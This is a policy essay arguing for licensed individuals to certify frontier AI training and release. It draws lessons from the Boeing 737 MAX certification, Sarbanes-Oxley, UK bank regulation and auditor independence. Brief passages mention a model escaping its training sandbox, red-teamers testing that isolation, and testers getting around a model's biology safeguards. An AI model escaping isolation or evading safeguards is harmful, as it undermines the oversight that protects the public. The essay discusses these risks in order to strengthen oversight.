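The FRONTIER Act would partly cover internal use. Besides the IVO's assessments of very large developers, it would require all large developers to send the government a summary of their own assessments of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. But developers would owe a public report only when they deploy a model, and the bill's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. IVO reports may also be six months apart, so a 12-week run could begin and end between two of them.

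Developers have started to tighten these controls themselves. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after a series of incidents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It was asking outside testers to use hardened sandboxes (isolated test computers), agree on the scope of each test and monitor it in real time. A signatory could certify most of these measures, because an engineer can inspect the computers and procedures involved.

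An internal-use certificate should specify which systems the model can access. A checkpoint that is safe enough to answer questions on an isolated computer may not be safe enough to edit the company's code. Moving it from the first use to the second should require a new approval, even if its weights have not changed.

Some harm could happen even earlier, before anyone has chosen a checkpoint to sign. Developers train agents by having them run code and use tools, so a model can act on real systems during training if its isolation fails. The signatory would therefore have to approve the isolation before training starts, and have someone test it by trying to break out.

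## Can a signatory refuse the company that pays?

A signatory who finds a gap in a training system's isolation can prevent harm only by refusing to sign. An architect with ten clients of similar size who refuses to sign for one of them loses about a tenth of the firm's income. A safety specialist at a frontier developer who refuses could lose their salary and unvested shares, and perhaps their career, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

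A law can give signatories the power to refuse by prohibiting training or release without a signature, but the company could still replace a signatory who refuses with one who is more willing to sign. American securities law addresses this problem for auditors by requiring a listed company that changes its auditor to disclose recent disagreements with the old one. The old auditor must also write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. If AI developers had to do the same when they replaced a signatory, the regulator would learn of a refusal even if the successor signed.

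The signatory also needs access to training records, failed tests and colleagues' objections to learn of problems that might justify refusing. They need protection from smaller punishments, such as a lower bonus, as well as from dismissal. They also need other possible employers. Evaluation organisations and government institutes hire such people but usually pay much less. A developer could reduce the conflict of interest by paying its signatory in cash, with no shares and no bonus that depends on releasing on time.

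### The in-house lawyer who refused

NiFhaolain and colleagues compare their AI Architect to an in-house solicitor and expect the law to protect one who puts the public before the employer. An American case suggests that a professional duty does not guarantee this protection.

Roger Balla was the in-house lawyer at Gambro, an Illinois company that distributed kidney dialysis equipment. In 1985 he told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of a shipment of defective dialysers. The company fired him, and he reported the shipment to the Food and Drug Administration, which seized it. In 1991 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let him sue for retaliatory discharge. It reasoned that his profession's rules already required him to report the danger, so he did not need a right to sue as an incentive.

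California's Supreme Court gave in-house lawyers more protection in 1994, so the answer depends on the state. An AI licensing law should therefore state explicitly that a signatory dismissed for refusing to sign can sue. Even then, the signatory would probably win money years after the company had released the model.

### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

Aviation has tested employed signatories on a much larger scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers appoint employees who approve much of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. Boeing has had about 1,000 of them, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. They have an insider's knowledge and the regulator's authority, but Boeing pays them.

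The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from one sensor, although the plane carried two.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012. The pilot described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The report also says that in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might bring "a greater certification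 and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

In its first version, MCAS could move the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that also let it act at low speed, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not reassess the redesigned system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Hours after the approval, it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

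The Department of Transportation's inspector general later compiled a timeline of the certification. Insurance Journal (2020), citing the timeline, reported that Boeing had given MCAS a less critical safety rating, so the system did not require more complex assessments. According to AIN (2020), FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

Some delegated employees had noticed the danger. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the employee did not take them to the FAA.

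The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings from another sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

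Boeing surveyed its delegated employees in 2016, while they were certifying the MAX. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of regulators also found evidence of such pressure, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing* (2019).

None of this proves that pressure silenced the employee who raised concerns in June 2016. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged that not every failure to inform the FAA broke its rules. But the case suggests that a right to go to the regulator is not enough, because people under pressure may not use it. A licensed AI signatory should have a duty to report a serious concern that colleagues have dismissed.

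The international panel concluded that, with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. Adequate government oversight would be hard to achieve for frontier AI while developers can outbid governments for specialists.

### What the 2020 reform changed

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that Boeing's delegation structure did not ensure that the employees in it were adequately independent.

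Congress had already responded by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the Act, the FAA approves each delegated employee individually, and these employees may speak to the agency directly. Manufacturers must disclose how systems like MCAS work and how they can fail. A company can face larger fines than before if its managers interfere with delegated employees. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing agreed in early 2021 to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases alleging earlier interference.

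The reform seems to have helped, but not enough. The Air Current reports that an expert panel credited Boeing with a restructuring that reduced opportunities for interference. But according to AVweb, the same panel found that employees still feared retaliation, which could affect their pay and ranking.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included pressing an employee with delegated FAA authority to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The employee had found that the aircraft did not comply. Boeing has since paid the full amount, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The fine, which also covered many other violations, was far less than the price of one airliner.

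The FAA nevertheless decided that Boeing had improved. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that after an eight-month review, the agency restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In November, the inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (*FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, Focal News, 2026).

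Occasional fines do little to offset an employer's daily control over pay and promotion. A regulator could approve an AI signatory's appointment and terms of employment, and require its consent before a developer removed the signatory. The signatory should also have no responsibility for getting the model released. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass.

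### Executives who certify

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX, had more power to stop the aircraft than any delegated employee. He was one of the two managers who approved the 2016 redesign. He later told committee staff that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. He had relied on the engineers' advice. After the first flight, Boeing gave him restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

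An executive's approval is therefore worth little unless the law makes the executive responsible for finding out. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, does this for company accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud by managers. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate risks up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful.

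Certification by the chief executive is probably the best model for a personal signature inside a company. A chief executive can stop a release, demand any document and overrule the sales department, so the signatory needs no protection from a superior. Certifying the controls also makes it harder for the chief executive to plead ignorance.

The evidence of its effect is mixed. In a 2008 study of American companies, Cohen, Dey and Lys found that companies manipulated their results less through accounting estimates after the Act, but more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also changed several other things, including the regulation of auditors, so the certificates may not explain the decline. Still, the study suggests that if executives had to certify only the tests before a public release, an AI company might take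 more risks with models that only its own staff use.

Prosecutors can also struggle to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, avoids part of this problem because regulators look at what executives did as well as what they knew. Regulators approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

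An AI executive's position is close to that of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their money. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British financial regulator, fined Abarca £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the supplier responsible for the platform. The regulator did not have to show that he had lied or had known the platform would fail.

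Most firms surveyed in the same regulator's 2020 evaluation said the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that its rules work. Nobody has a comparison group of similar British banks without the regime.

"Reasonable steps" also has a clearer meaning in banking, where regulators have decades of experience with what competent managers do. An AI regulator could start with failures the industry already knows about, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

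### Who approves frontier models inside the companies

Of the frontier safety frameworks in force at the end of 2025, Anthropic's came closest to naming a signatory. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, then informed its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had appointed co-founder Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. A co-founder is hard to intimidate but also has a large stake in the company's success.

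At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee made the final decision. A board committee could reverse that decision. Google DeepMind's framework left approval to corporate governance bodies and did not name a responsible individual.

None of these people needed a professional licence for the role, and each company could change the role by amending its own framework. But the arrangements do identify who could sign if a law required it. OpenAI also separates advice from decision, which would suit a licensing regime in which the specialist signs the advice and the chief executive signs the decision.

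The EU Code of Practice calls for developers to assign responsibility for severe risks at each level of the organisation, including to senior managers. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows the framework. Both let the developer choose the people, and neither requires an executive to certify a model personally.

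### What whistleblower laws protect

The same laws do more for employees who report danger. Under SB 53, as Kodama and Chen explain, employees in California who assess or manage risk may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

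California protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. That could include a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk or a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

The EU Code requires developers to keep risk staff independent, give them adequate resources, and reward them for estimating risk correctly. Developers must allow employees to challenge decisions about risk and must not retaliate against those who report severe risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

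These rules mainly protect people who disclose something, but a signatory may refuse to approve a model without disclosing anything. California also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. A licensing statute could make it an offence to sign without responsible control or while a serious concern is unresolved. A signatory who refused on those grounds would then be refusing to break the law.

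### Assessors who depend on the developer

An outside assessor has no manager at the developer, but may depend on the company for fees and for access to its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also points out that assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days. With so little time, an assessor can easily miss problems that would embarrass the developer.

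The history of credit rating agencies suggests that reviewers can become more lenient when the companies they review pay them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's originally charged investors for ratings of how likely bonds were to be repaid. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. A 2012 study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

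Both agencies rated the same bonds, so differences between bonds cannot explain the gap in their ratings. The comparison does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong, but agencies paid by issuers later badly misjudged mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

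In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, working with the state regulator, tested a remedy on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned each factory an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also rewarded auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then reduced their pollution.

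The experiment combined several changes, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from assignment or pooled payment alone. Repeating the measurements probably mattered a lot, and would be only partly possible for AI. A second team can rerun a cyber test on the same checkpoint and settings, but it cannot check a judgement about catastrophic risk by repeating a measurement.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an AI clearinghouse that would also assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from industry fees. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditor's findings could presumably leave. The Federation warns that federal agencies have become more exposed to partisan influence. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would therefore be safer than letting an official make each choice.

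A compulsory levy could be small. If frontier developers together had $100 billion in annual revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, enough for 200 assessors at $500,000 each, including computing costs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of dedicated frontier safety evaluation probably employs only a few hundred people.

They also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. This should work for ordinary accidents. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so the insurer of a company with $1 billion of cover would have little reason to distinguish a $10 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. A levy avoids this problem, but it gives assessors no financial reason to be accurate unless somebody checks their work.

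### Does a signature create a scapegoat?

Critics can reasonably fear that a company would choose a fairly junior signatory, ignore that person's warnings, and point to the signature after a disaster. Something like this may have happened after the 737 MAX crashes. US prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. His lawyers argued that Boeing engineers had not told him about the redesign of MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing had settled its own criminal case in January 2021 by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion.

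NiFhaolain and colleagues reply that personal responsibility would not absolve the company. British regulators held both TSB and Abarca liable. They fined the bank, which had decided to go ahead, £48.65 million, nearly 600 times as much as they fined Abarca. His fine still gave other technology chiefs a personal reason to question a supplier's assurances.

The developer should remain liable for harm even if the model had a valid signature, and the signatory should be responsible only for his or her own conduct, such as signing without reading the test results. The law would have to make this explicit, because a company could otherwise cite the qualified professional's approval as a defense.

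The signatory also needs a way to record disagreement before anything goes wrong. Suppose a signatory refuses to approve a model because testers found a way around its biology safeguards, and the chief executive thinks the objection is exaggerated. The company could appeal to the regulator, which might appoint an outside assessor to decide within two weeks. If the assessor sided with the company, the chief executive would sign the release instead, and the signatory's written objection would stay on file. The company could then release the model but could not later blame the signatory.
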